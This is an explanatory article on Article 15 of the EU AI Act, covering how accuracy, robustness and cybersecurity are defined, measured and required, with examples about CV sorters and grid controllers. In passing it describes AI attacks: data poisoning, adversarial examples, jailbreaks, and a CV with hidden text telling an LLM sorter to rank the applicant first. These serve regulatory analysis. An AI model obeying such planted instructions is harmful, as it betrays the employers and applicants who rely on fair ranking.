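# Robustness and resilience of AI systems under Article 15 of the EU AI Act

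## What does Article 15 require, and of whom?

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure against attack throughout their lifecycle. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The EU adopted it in June 2024 and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules apply in stages, and Article 15 does not apply yet.

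The Act grades AI systems by risk. *AI Act*, an overview page from the European Commission, the EU's executive, lists four levels. The highest covers nine banned practices, including social scoring, and the lowest covers most AI systems, which pose little or no risk. High-risk systems are just below the banned practices, and a company may sell them in the EU only if they meet the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. Article 15 is the last of these, after the articles on risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency and human oversight.

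### Which systems are high-risk

Two annexes to the Act determine which AI systems are high-risk. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo a conformity assessment by an outside body. The Commission's example is an AI application in robot-assisted surgery. Under the definition as amended in July 2026, a safety component is a part whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Software that only adds convenience or tunes performance does not count, unless its failure would endanger someone.

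Among the products covered by Annex I, Article 15 applies directly only to those in Section A. For products in Section B, which include cars and aircraft, the EU is to write corresponding requirements into the laws for each sector. The same July 2026 amendments moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so the maker of an AI-controlled industrial press will meet these requirements through the EU's Machinery Regulation, once the Commission has added them there.

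Annex III lists AI systems by use instead of by product. INNOQ's *Annex III*, a copy of the list with plain-language summaries, gives eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Software that sorts CVs for a recruiter is a standard example. Another is a safety component in the electricity supply, because its failure could put lives at risk and disrupt social and economic activity, according to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page.

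Article 6(3) exempts from high-risk status some Annex III systems that have little bearing on the decision they feed into. According to *High risk AI systems*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the exemption never applies to a system that profiles individuals, which a CV sorter will usually do.

### Providers and deployers

The Act divides responsibility mainly between two roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority, except for private purposes. If a software firm in California sells a CV sorter to a Belgian retailer, the firm is the provider, even though it is outside the EU, and the retailer is the deployer. A company that builds such a tool for its own hiring is both, because "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use.

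Providers must ensure that their high-risk AI systems comply with Article 15, although the article never mentions them. Its sentences either have the AI system as their subject or name no one, as in "Technical and organisational measures shall be taken". The provider's duty comes from Article 16, which requires providers to ensure that their high-risk systems meet the whole set of requirements and to demonstrate this to an authority on a reasoned request. Deployers have their own duties elsewhere in the Act, but they are not responsible for the system's design.

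The role of provider can also pass to another firm. If the Belgian retailer puts its own name on the CV sorter or substantially modifies it, the retailer becomes the provider and must comply with Article 15. The original firm must then cooperate, which under the amended Article 25 includes handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving the new provider access for testing. The original firm is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

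Article 15 applies to the whole AI system, meaning everything that goes into use. This includes the model, its sensors or input forms, the thresholds that turn a score into a decision, the interface, and any backup. The model is a mathematical function whose parameters a developer has fitted to data. Many providers will not have trained the model in their product, but they are still responsible for the whole system. Article 25 gives them some help by requiring suppliers to agree in writing to provide the information and technical access that providers need. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

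### The five paragraphs

The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives a short summary followed by the full legal text. The summary is not binding and is less precise than the law in places. For example, it covers only measures to prevent cyber-attacks, while the legal text also covers detection and response.

Under the general duty in paragraph 1, high-risk systems must "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. The paragraph does not specify a level or a test for what is appropriate, and lawyers and engineers disagree about how to determine it.

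The consistency requirement means that a good test result at launch is not enough. A common cause of declining performance is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. For example, a CV sorter trained on applications from 2019 will later receive CVs with job titles and qualifications that did not exist then, and its rankings can get worse even if none of the CVs contains an error.

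Paragraph 2 places a light duty on the Commission and imposes none on providers. The Commission must "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, working with stakeholders and with bodies that specialise in metrology (the science of measurement) and benchmarking. But the wording does not suspend paragraph 1 until the benchmarks exist, so a provider could hardly use their absence as an excuse.

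Paragraph 3 requires the instructions for use to state the system's levels of accuracy and the metrics used to measure them. It does not mention robustness, but Article 13, on transparency, requires the same instructions to cover the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider has tested the system and which a deployer can expect. The instructions must also describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels. If the provider knows that the CV sorter does badly on scanned documents, the retailer should be able to read that in the instructions.

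Paragraph 4 covers unintended problems. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies inside the system or in its surroundings, particularly when they come from its interaction with people or other systems. Engineers would call most of these perturbations, a term Article 15 does not use. A perturbation is a change to a system's inputs or surroundings, accidental or deliberate, that may alter its output, such as a failed voltage sensor in a power grid or a typing mistake in a CV.

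Under the same paragraph, a provider may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. In a grid, this could be a second sensor on the same line or a simple rule-based controller that takes over when the AI system fails. Because the verb is "may", redundancy is one way to meet the requirement but is not itself required.

The last part of paragraph 4 applies only to systems that continue to learn after release, which excludes models whose parameters stay fixed. It addresses feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs. For example, the CV sorter might keep learning from the retailer's hiring record. Applicants it ranks low do not get hired, so the record never contains evidence that the sorter misjudged them, and an initial bias can grow stronger with every round. Providers must develop such systems to eliminate the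 risk of biased outputs feeding back in this way, or reduce it as far as possible, and must mitigate any loops that remain.

Deliberate interference is the subject of paragraph 5. High-risk systems must be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several kinds of attack that are specific to AI:

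- data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training data;
- model poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates a pre-trained component that the developer builds on;
- adversarial examples, also called model evasion;
- attacks on confidentiality, for instance to extract personal data from a model.

"Model flaws" also appear in the list, although a flaw is something that an attacker exploits and not an attack.

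An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err. Images are the classic case. An attacker can change the pixels of an X-ray by amounts too small for a radiologist to notice and still flip the model's diagnosis. Unlike ordinary perturbations, adversarial ones come from a search for the change that does the most damage, so tests with random noise reveal little about how a model will handle them.

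A high-risk AI system can also meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements. The system counts as compliant if it falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law. This route does not cover the accuracy or robustness requirements.

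### Recital 75 and the missing definitions

An EU regulation opens with numbered recitals, which give the reasons for its articles. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 75* explains robustness. It calls technical robustness "a key requirement" and lists much the same problems as paragraph 4 (errors, faults, inconsistencies), but adds "unexpected situations". This broad phrase seems to cover distribution shift, where the world has changed even though nothing in the system has failed.

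The recital is also more concrete than the article about fail-safe plans, which it describes as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when certain anomalies occur or when it is running outside boundaries fixed in advance. An example would be a grid controller that hands over to a human operator once its readings leave the range it was designed for. According to the recital, failure to protect against such risks could affect safety or harm fundamental rights through wrong or biased outputs.

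Courts use recitals to interpret unclear provisions, and Article 15 leaves much to interpret. But recitals do not create obligations. The EU's Court of Justice held in its 1998 *Nilsson* judgment that the preamble to a legal act has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the act's provisions. An authority could therefore cite recital 75 to support a particular reading of paragraph 4, but could not penalise a provider merely for lacking the interruption mechanism, which the recital in any case offers only as an example.

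Neither text defines its main terms. Article 3 of the Act defines dozens of terms, including ones as narrow as "sandbox plan", and it defines the performance of an AI system as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, but it does not define robustness or resilience. Paragraph 4 refers first to "resilient" systems and then to how their "robustness" can be achieved, and does not make clear whether these are one property or two. The amendments of July 2026 added only two definitions to Article 3, both for categories of company size.

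### From when

Article 15 was originally due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I systems a year later. The EU postponed both dates through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Lewis Silkin, this was the first formal set of amendments to the Act. The regulation was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later.

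Under Article 1(40) of the amending regulation, the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I. According to Recital 40 of the same regulation, the dates were postponed because technical standards, guidance and the national authorities that will supervise the rules were not ready on time.

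The Digital Omnibus on AI did not change the wording of Article 15. Its list of amendments skips from Article 11 to Article 17, and the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no changes to the article's five paragraphs. However, Article 15 may not apply in full to some products. A new Article 2(13) allows the application of Articles 9 to 15 to be limited for Annex I systems where a product law in Section A already gives equal or higher protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this concerns, so the maker of a surgical robot does not yet know whether all of Article 15 will apply.

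A provider that lawfully placed at least one unit of a given type and model on the market before the relevant date may keep selling further units without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A CV sorter launched in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt from Article 15 indefinitely, but the same product launched five weeks later could not. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must take the steps needed to comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

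## How are accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity told apart, and how much of each is required?

The Act does not define accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. Robustness is also a new term in EU legislation, so no earlier law defines it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets robustness (paragraph 4) as protection against problems that arise unintentionally, and cybersecurity (paragraph 5) as protection against problems caused deliberately. Both are meant to keep the system performing consistently.

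Suppose a hospital replaces its X-ray machine and the new images have slightly different contrast. A diagnostic model trained on the old images starts to make mistakes. This is a robustness problem because nobody intended the mistakes. If someone alters the pixels of an image to hide a tumour, the model's mistake may look the same to the doctor, but it is a cybersecurity problem.

Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" both for a model's ability to cope with noise and distribution shift (non-adversarial robustness) and for its ability to withstand adversarial examples (adversarial robustness). Nolte and colleagues read the Act's term "robustness" as covering only the first. On their reading, tests against adversarial examples provide evidence for the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15(5), even if the test report has "robustness" in its title.

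The paper offers this mapping as a simple heuristic, and the match is not exact. Its cybersecurity category also includes theft of a model's parameters, attacks that flood a system with requests until it stops responding, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a language model ignore its safety rules.

If adversarial examples were classified as a robustness issue, a provider could not deal with them through the Cyber Resilience Act, because recital 77 of the AI Act, quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), reserves that route for cybersecurity. Paragraphs 4 and 5 of Article 15 also describe the required level differently, and only paragraph 4 mentions organisational measures.

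### The evidence for this reading

The best evidence of how robustness and cybersecurity differ is the text of Article 15. Paragraph 4 lists errors, faults and inconsistencies, while paragraph 5 names adversarial examples and data poisoning in a passage about cybersecurity.

Nolte and colleagues find further support in the drafting history. The Act builds on the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group appointed by the Commission published in 2019. The guidelines' principle of "technical robustness and safety" included resilience against attacks and, according to Nolte and colleagues, did not mention cybersecurity. The Commission's 2020 *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* still listed resilience to attacks under "robustness and accuracy". The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act was the first official document to separate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity,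 and it moved attacks to cybersecurity. On this account, the drafters started with a broad idea of robustness and then deliberately took attacks out of it.

Later evidence points the same way but is weaker. The European Parliament's 2023 amendments, which EUR-Lex shows beside the Commission's proposal, would have added to the robustness paragraph a requirement that providers of systems that keep learning address "malicious manipulation of inputs" as well as feedback loops. The final Act does not contain those words. Their omission fits a division between accidents and attacks, but the negotiators may have thought that the next paragraph's provision on data poisoning made them unnecessary.

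The legislature kept the same division in 2026. Recital 37 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the risks that the high-risk requirements address, and names "poor robustness or accuracy" separately from vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties. Some technical papers also follow this division. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on standards for testing robustness, describes the robustness requirement in terms of errors, faults and inconsistencies. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) extracts the risks implied by Articles 9 to 15. It lists insufficient accuracy, lack of robustness and vulnerability to attacks separately, taking all three from Article 15(1).

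### Two legal difficulties

Recital 27 of the Act does not fit this distinction between robustness and cybersecurity, because it includes resilience against attempts to alter the use or performance of an AI system under "technical robustness". That is close to the wording of Article 15(5), which deals with cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues regard this as a remnant of the drafting process, because the recital refers to the 2019 guidelines and repeats their vocabulary. That explanation is plausible, and a recital cannot override an article in any case.

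The Cybersecurity Act, Regulation (EU) 2019/881, causes a more serious difficulty. It set up the EU's system of cybersecurity certificates, and it defines cybersecurity as the activities needed to protect network and information systems, their users and other affected persons from cyber threats. The law counts anything that might happen, or that someone might do, as a cyber threat if it could harm these systems or the people concerned. This definition doesn't require an attacker, so a flood in a server room would count. Nolte and colleagues note that the law's provisions on certificates expressly cover accidental causes as well as unauthorised acts.

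The AI Act splits this broad concept by moving accidents to robustness, a split the authors consider artificial. But Article 42(2) of the AI Act treats a high-risk system with a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act as compliant with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. This suggests that the Cybersecurity Act's definition applies, in which case "cybersecurity" in the AI Act would also cover accidents, and the distinction between paragraphs 4 and 5 of Article 15 would be less clear.

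The conflict is probably less damaging in practice than it looks, because Article 42(2) applies only to the extent that the certificate covers the requirements of Article 15. If a grid operator's supplier holds a certificate that covers break-ins and power cuts, an authority can still ask how the system copes with a faulty voltage sensor. It is unclear whether a certificate that covers such faults could count towards paragraph 4, since Article 42(2) mentions only cybersecurity.

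### Authors who use robustness more broadly

Other writers still treat deliberate attacks as a matter of robustness. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) examine how the Act applies to AI agents, which are systems that pursue complex goals over many steps with little human supervision. When discussing misuse, they describe robustness under Article 15 as a system's ability to keep operating as intended when users or third parties deliberately try to subvert its safeguards. They explain in a footnote that this passage concerns only adversarial robustness and that they discuss the non-adversarial kind elsewhere. They therefore distinguish the two kinds but, like engineers, call both "robustness".

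*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which matches the Act's requirements with technical checks, does the same. It summarises Article 15 under the heading "Technical Robustness and Safety" and includes data drift, adversarial attacks and component failures. The heading is the name of a principle in the 2019 guidelines, which the Act's drafters had stopped using.

These authors do not argue against the narrower reading, and for most purposes the two readings differ only in their labels, since a provider must deal with both accidents and attacks under either. For legal questions, Nolte and colleagues' reading is better because it fits the text of paragraphs 4 and 5 and explains why they are separate.

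Some cases are hard to place. Suppose a job applicant hides text in a CV instructing the language model that sorts applications to rank the applicant first. The applicant acts deliberately, but paragraph 5 covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties", and the employer invited the applicant to submit a CV. The sensible reading is that the invitation did not extend to manipulating the ranking. Otherwise paragraph 5 would miss many adversarial examples, which often arrive through the ordinary input channel.

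Intent can also be a matter of degree. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its AI model Claude run an office vending machine. Employees talked the agent into steep discounts, and it did not detect that they were exploiting its pricing. A vending machine is not a high-risk system, but an agent that assessed loan applications could have the same weakness. Asking for a better deal is normal, but at some point persistent asking becomes an attack. The system needs to withstand both, so a provider gains little by deciding exactly where that point is.

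Paragraph 5 also distinguishes ordinary security vulnerabilities from "AI specific vulnerabilities", for which it prescribes its list of countermeasures. Nolte and colleagues propose telling them apart by imagining that the AI model is replaced with a program that follows rules written by people. If the vulnerability would disappear, it is specific to AI. A stolen administrator password would be just as dangerous after the swap, so it is an ordinary vulnerability. An attack that depends on imperceptible changes to an X-ray would usually fail against simple written rules, so it exploits an AI-specific vulnerability.

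The test gives less clear results for cruder tricks. Repeating keywords in a CV easily fools a rule that counts them, and it easily fools many trained models too. Whether the vulnerability "disappears" depends on which rules we imagine replacing the model with. The same paper suggests reading "model flaws", the vague last item in the list in paragraph 5, as flaws that allow someone to exploit an AI-specific vulnerability.

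### Accuracy and the choice of metric

In machine learning, accuracy usually means the share of predictions that are correct, but it can also mean, more loosely, that a system does its job well. Nolte and colleagues conclude from the phrase "the relevant accuracy metrics" in Article 15(3) that the Act uses the looser sense. On this reading, accuracy is an objective, and the provider chooses how to measure it based on the system's purpose, the kind of model and the data.

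Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, limits the provider's choice. It requires the provider to state the overall expected accuracy for the intended purpose and the accuracy for specific persons or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. If a CV sorter is right 94% of the time overall but only 80% of the time for applicants with foreign degrees, its provider would have to report both figures.

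Robustness is often measured as the drop in accuracy between ordinary and perturbed test data, with a smaller drop meaning better robustness. The size of the drop can depend heavily on the metric used for accuracy.

Suppose a provider compares two CV sorters, A and B, on 1,000 applications, of which 100 come from suitable candidates. On clean files, each sorter selects 80 of the suitable candidates and wrongly selects 40 of the 900 unsuitable ones. The provider then runs the same applications as poor-quality scans. Sorter A now selects too few candidates, with only 50 suitable and 20 unsuitable. Sorter B selects too many, with 78 suitable and 90 unsuitable.

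| Metric | Both, clean files | A, scans | B, scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all decisions that are correct | 94.0% | 93.0% | 88.8% |
| Recall (share of suitable candidates selected) | 80.0% | 50.0% | 78.0% |
| Precision (share of selected candidates who are suitable) | 66.7% | 71.4% | 46.4% |
| F1 score (combines recall and precision) | 72.7% | 58.8% | 58.2% |

Four metrics computed from the same decisions give different answers about which system is more robust to bad scans. By the share of correct decisions, A is clearly more robust, because it loses one percentage point and B loses more than five. By recall, B is far more robust, because it loses two points and A loses thirty. They are almost level on F1 score, and A's precision improves on bad scans.

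The share of correct decisions is misleading here because most candidates are unsuitable. A program that rejected everyone would be right 90% of the time on both clean files and scans, so it would show no drop in accuracy despite being useless. A robustness figure therefore means little without the starting level of performance and a metric that reflects the harm at stake. When the harm is that the sorter wrongly rejects an applicant, recall matters most.

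This leaves room for abuse. Researchers on algorithmic fairness use the term "fairness hacking" for choosing the metric that makes a system look fair, and Nolte and colleagues warn of a similar "robustness hacking". They want technical standards and Commission guidelines to specify how a provider should choose its accuracy measure, especially when the provider also uses it for robustness.

Some tasks may have no suitable metric. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that distributes scarce housing assistance. It has to weigh efficiency, fairness and local policy, and no single allocation is correct. A provider could measure how often the agent agrees with experienced officials, but that would show only that it follows past practice. Gardhouse and colleagues consider robustness more useful for such systems because it concerns the stability of behaviour under changing conditions,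 but they find the Act's version of it too narrow for agents. It emphasises technical faults and backups, and barely covers an agent that pursues its goal in a way nobody intended.

### The level required by paragraph 1

Under Article 8(1) of the Act, the "appropriate level" in Article 15(1) depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art in AI and related technologies. Recital 74 repeats both criteria.

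The required level depends on the system's purpose. A model that helps control an electricity grid has to cope with a missing sensor reading within moments, while a CV sorter can set an unreadable file aside for a person to review. The level also changes over time with the state of the art. The phrase "generally acknowledged" suggests that a provider need not adopt a technique that one laboratory published last month, but cannot indefinitely keep using methods the field has abandoned.

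Article 9, on risk management, limits how much is required by accepting that some risk will remain after the provider has taken its measures, as long as the provider can judge that risk acceptable. It also refers to an "appropriate balance" between the measures for different requirements. Because Article 9 describes risk management as a continuous process, Nolte and colleagues conclude that a provider must regularly reassess and update the appropriate level, including after launch.

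Providers have to balance these properties because improving one can weaken another. Some machine-learning studies have found that training a model to resist perturbations lowers its accuracy on clean data. Other researchers argue that a model can achieve both, and the question remains open. A provider facing such a trade-off has to find its own balance and explain it in the technical documentation, as Annex IV requires for any trade-offs made to comply with the Act. Nolte and colleagues do not expect standards to prescribe a fixed ratio between the properties.

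Article 13(3)(b) requires the instructions for use to state the chosen level. If a provider states that its sorter finds 78% of suitable candidates on poor scans and an authority measures 50%, the discrepancy is a problem for the provider regardless of what level is considered appropriate. But a provider that accurately reported 50% could still fall short of Article 15(1), because disclosing a low level does not make it lawful.

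### Is the duty stricter for accidents than for attacks?

Paragraphs 4 and 5 add to the general rule in different words. Towards errors, faults and inconsistencies, systems must be "as resilient as possible". Towards attacks, they must be "resilient", and the technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". (Whether "resilient" implies recovery after a failure is a separate question, which a later section discusses.)

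Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, while Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", which sounds like a demand for the maximum. Nolte and colleagues reconcile the two by treating paragraph 1 as the general principle and paragraph 4 as its specification, so the appropriate level of robustness is the highest possible one. However, they also apply the limits in Articles 8 and 9, which make the required level depend on purpose, residual risk and balance. "Possible" therefore cannot mean whatever is technically possible regardless of these limits. The phrase may matter most when a provider knew of a feasible improvement and did not make it, because the provider should then be able to explain why.

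Nolte and colleagues infer from the same wording that the duty is stricter for accidents than for attacks. They argue that errors and faults are mostly within the provider's control, so the law can require more care in preventing them. Attackers are harder to control and adapt to each new defence, so the law can set a slightly lower standard for attacks.

The drafting history does little to support this argument. In the Commission's 2021 proposal, as reproduced on EUR-Lex, both paragraphs simply said "resilient". Parliament's 2023 amendments changed this to "as resilient as possible" in the sentence on errors but not in the sentence on attacks. However, the same amendments made the provisions on attacks more demanding. The proposal had required measures to prevent and control attacks, and Parliament added measures to detect, respond to and resolve them. It also added model poisoning and confidentiality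 attacks to the list of attacks, and wanted paragraph 1 to require "security by design and by default". The final text includes the longer list but not the phrase about security by design. Parliament is unlikely to have made these changes if it wanted a more lenient standard for attacks. The wording may differ only because one sentence was edited and the other wasn't.

The wording can also support the opposite conclusion. "As resilient as possible" lets a provider reply that nothing more was possible, an excuse that "resilient" alone does not allow. A separate sentence in paragraph 5 softens the duty by tying it to the circumstances and risks, but this can also raise the standard. Attackers have strong reasons to target an electricity grid, and a successful attack could cut off a city's power, so the appropriate level of protection for a grid controller may be very high.

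The point about control is partly right, because an attacker who meets a defence will look for a way around it, whereas a voltage sensor doesn't start failing in new ways because an engineer has installed a backup. Nobody can foresee every attack, and no known defence gives complete protection. But many unintended problems are also outside the provider's control. The maker of a CV sorter can't influence which job titles companies invent next year or which scanners applicants use. It does control how it trains the model, which affects how well the model withstands both bad scans and adversarial examples.

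The wording thus gives some support to a stricter duty for accidents, but not enough for a provider to rely on. The required level depends on purpose and risk in either case. If a provider tested thoroughly for faults but only lightly for attacks because of two words in paragraph 4, it would be in a weak position after a successful attack.

The level required by paragraph 5 also depends on the "relevant" circumstances, but the Act does not explain which circumstances are relevant. Nolte and colleagues think the word could cover only important circumstances or, by comparison with Article 13(3)(b), all known and foreseeable ones. The broader meaning would be convenient in practice, because the provider already has to describe the same circumstances in the instructions.

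### Consistent performance over the lifecycle

Paragraph 1 also requires systems to perform "consistently" throughout their "lifecycle". The Act defines neither word, and its definition of performance does not specify how much variation is acceptable.

Nolte and colleagues suggest looking at how machine-learning researchers measure stability, often by the variance of a metric over time. Variance is the average squared distance of the values from their mean. Suppose a grid controller's fault detector finds 91%, 90%, 92% and 91% of faults in four successive quarters. The mean is 91% and the variance is 0.5. A second detector finds 97%, 85%, 96% and 86%. Its mean is also 91%, but its variance is 30.5, so an operator would find it much harder to rely on.

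Variance alone would be a poor legal test. A detector that found 60% of faults in every quarter would have zero variance but still perform badly. One that found 94%, then 92%, 90% and 88%, would have a variance of only 5, although its steady decline should worry the operator more than random ups and downs would. It is more useful to interpret "consistently" as requiring the system to stay at or above the appropriate level, with variance as one of several warning signs. Some fluctuation is unavoidable, because the random starting values in training and the sampling of test data change the results. Nolte and colleagues leave the acceptable amount to standards and guidelines, since it depends on the context.

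Gardhouse and colleagues add that a measure of consistency has the same weaknesses as the underlying metric. If nobody can say what a correct housing decision is, measuring how correctness varies over time does not help.

"Lifecycle" is also unclear, because other parts of the Act, such as Article 12(1) on logging, use the word "lifetime". The two may be synonyms, or "lifetime" may mean the period in which the system operates and "lifecycle" everything from the first design to decommissioning. Even under the broader meaning, a half-finished prototype would not have to be robust, because Article 2(8) exempts testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Nolte and colleagues suggest that the legislature chose "lifecycle" to make providers think about these properties while they design a system, not just when it is ready for release. That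 fits the opening of paragraph 1, which concerns how providers design and develop systems.

The rule on feedback loops in paragraph 4 leaves out systems with fixed parameters, but these can also influence their own later inputs. If applicants discover that a CV sorter rewards certain phrases and all start to use them, the phrases will no longer indicate anything about the applicant, and the sorter's accuracy will fall even though the model has not changed. According to Nolte and colleagues, a provider may still have to address such loops under the consistency requirement in paragraph 1.

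### Components and the whole system

Most machine-learning research on robustness concerns models, while Article 15 applies to whole systems, so a provider with good test results for its model may still know little about the product. Nolte and colleagues argue that the article requires an assessment of each component. They cite paragraph 5, which lists training data, pre-trained components, inputs and the model as separate targets of attack, and paragraph 4, which allows a backup to compensate for the failure of another part. The provider would then aggregate the component results to determine the system's performance.

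The aggregation needs care because the result depends on how the components are combined and whether their failures are independent. If a grid controller needs a sensor, a data link and a model, each of which works 99% of the time, and their failures are independent, all three work together only about 97% of the time. With two independent sensors, at least one works 99.99% of the time. But if both sensors run on the same power supply, their failures are not independent, and the figure could be much closer to 99%.

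Components that each work correctly can also fail in combination. Suppose the software that reads the sensor fills gaps by repeating the last value, as its specification requires. The model performs well on genuine readings but infers from the repeated value that the grid is stable. The software and the model would each pass separate tests, but the controller would still miss the fault. Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that such interdependencies make evaluation challenging.

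It therefore seems better to treat component tests as necessary evidence and to test the assembled system as well, since the duty in paragraph 1 applies to the system. Assessing the whole system can also help the provider. A model that performs badly when readings are missing does not necessarily make the product unlawful if the system detects the gap and switches to a reliable backup.

### Organisational measures

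Paragraph 4 requires "technical and organisational measures" against errors, faults and inconsistencies, while paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions. Organisational measures concern people and procedures, for example a rule that someone reviews the sorter's error rate every month and has the authority to withdraw the sorter.

The omission of organisational measures is surprising because other EU laws on security mention both technical and organisational measures. Examples are Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation and Article 21 of the NIS 2 Directive, the EU's cybersecurity law for essential and important sectors. Legal scholars criticised the gap while the Act was being negotiated. Nolte and colleagues leave open whether the concept of cybersecurity implicitly includes organisational measures or whether providers may omit them. They add that the gap matters less in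 practice because Article 26(1) obliges deployers to take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to its instructions.

The drafting history again suggests an accident. Parliament added the reference to organisational measures and the phrase "as resilient as possible" in the same amendment, which concerned only the sentence on errors. A provider also probably couldn't comply with paragraph 5 by technical means alone, because it requires, where appropriate, measures to respond to attacks and resolve them. Software can raise an alarm, but somebody has to decide whether to take the system offline and whom to inform.

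Article 15 refers to "robustness", while recitals 27 and 75 refer to "technical robustness". Nolte and colleagues think the two terms may be synonyms, with the longer one left over from the 2019 guidelines. But they also see an argument that robustness in Article 15 is the wider concept, with organisational measures as its non-technical part.

### General-purpose models under Article 55

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and are built by other companies into their own products. Large language models are the main example. The strictest of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities are advanced enough that they could significantly affect the EU market, public health or safety, or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has capabilities this advanced if its training took more than 10^25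 computing operations.

Article 55(1)(d) requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Nolte and colleagues found no equivalent duty of robustness, and the Act does not explain the omission. They suspect that it results from the political negotiations, since the first draft did not deal with general-purpose models and the legislature added the rules later, under intense media attention. Providers of general-purpose models without systemic risk have neither duty under these rules.

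The word "adequate" probably sets the same standard as "appropriate" in Article 15. The French, Spanish, German and Italian versions of the Act each use one word for both terms, and recital 115, on the cybersecurity of general-purpose models, uses both English words in the same sentence. Still, "adequate" can suggest a bare minimum in English, and a lower standard could make sense because the provider of a general-purpose model cannot know all the ways others will use it.

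Recital 115 also makes the line between accidents and attacks less clear, because it lists "accidental model leakage" among the threats that cybersecurity should protect a model against. For general-purpose models, at least, cybersecurity seems to include some accidents, as it does in the Cybersecurity Act.

Article 55 does regulate some unintended failures, because it also requires providers to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, the code of practice that details these duties covers the risk that a model escapes effective human control, which can happen without an attacker. But this applies only to risks on a very large scale, and a language model that misreads badly scanned CVs would fall far below it.

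The gap matters to companies that build high-risk systems on another company's model. If a firm uses a large language model in its CV sorter, Article 15 makes the firm responsible for how the sorter handles bad scans and unfamiliar job titles. The company that trained the model has no explicit duty to make it robust to either. That company must give the firm enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations well, but Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act does not specify how detailed this information must be. The firm might receive only a general warning that the model may make mistakes, and would then have to run its own tests to find out how the model behaves on the documents its customers use.

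## What is robustness, and how does local robustness differ from global robustness?

ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terminology, defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances". Nobody can test this, because there is no complete list of circumstances. For example, a CV sorter would have to cope with torn pages, CVs in any language and power cuts. Read literally, the definition also excludes every real system, since every system fails under some circumstances.

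Engineers therefore define robustness requirements for specific conditions. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) consider it generally impractical to measure a system's overall robustness, but feasible to measure its resistance to specific, well-defined conditions. Their example is a driverless regional train, which must cope with fog and heavy rain. A driverless vehicle inside a factory usually doesn't have to. A testable requirement specifies which perturbations the system must withstand, how large they can be, how much the output may change, and for which inputs this must hold. Local robustness covers inputs close to one given input, while global robustness covers every input in a stated domain.

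### Local robustness

Take one input x₀, such as a particular X-ray, and a number ε (epsilon) for the largest perturbation allowed. A classifier f is locally robust at x₀ if it gives the same output for every input within that distance:

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε: f(x) = f(x₀)

The expression ‖x − x₀‖ is the distance between the two inputs. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the choice of distance open, but researchers often use the largest change to any single number in the input. For images, ε = 2/255 then means that every colour value of every pixel may change, each by at most 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

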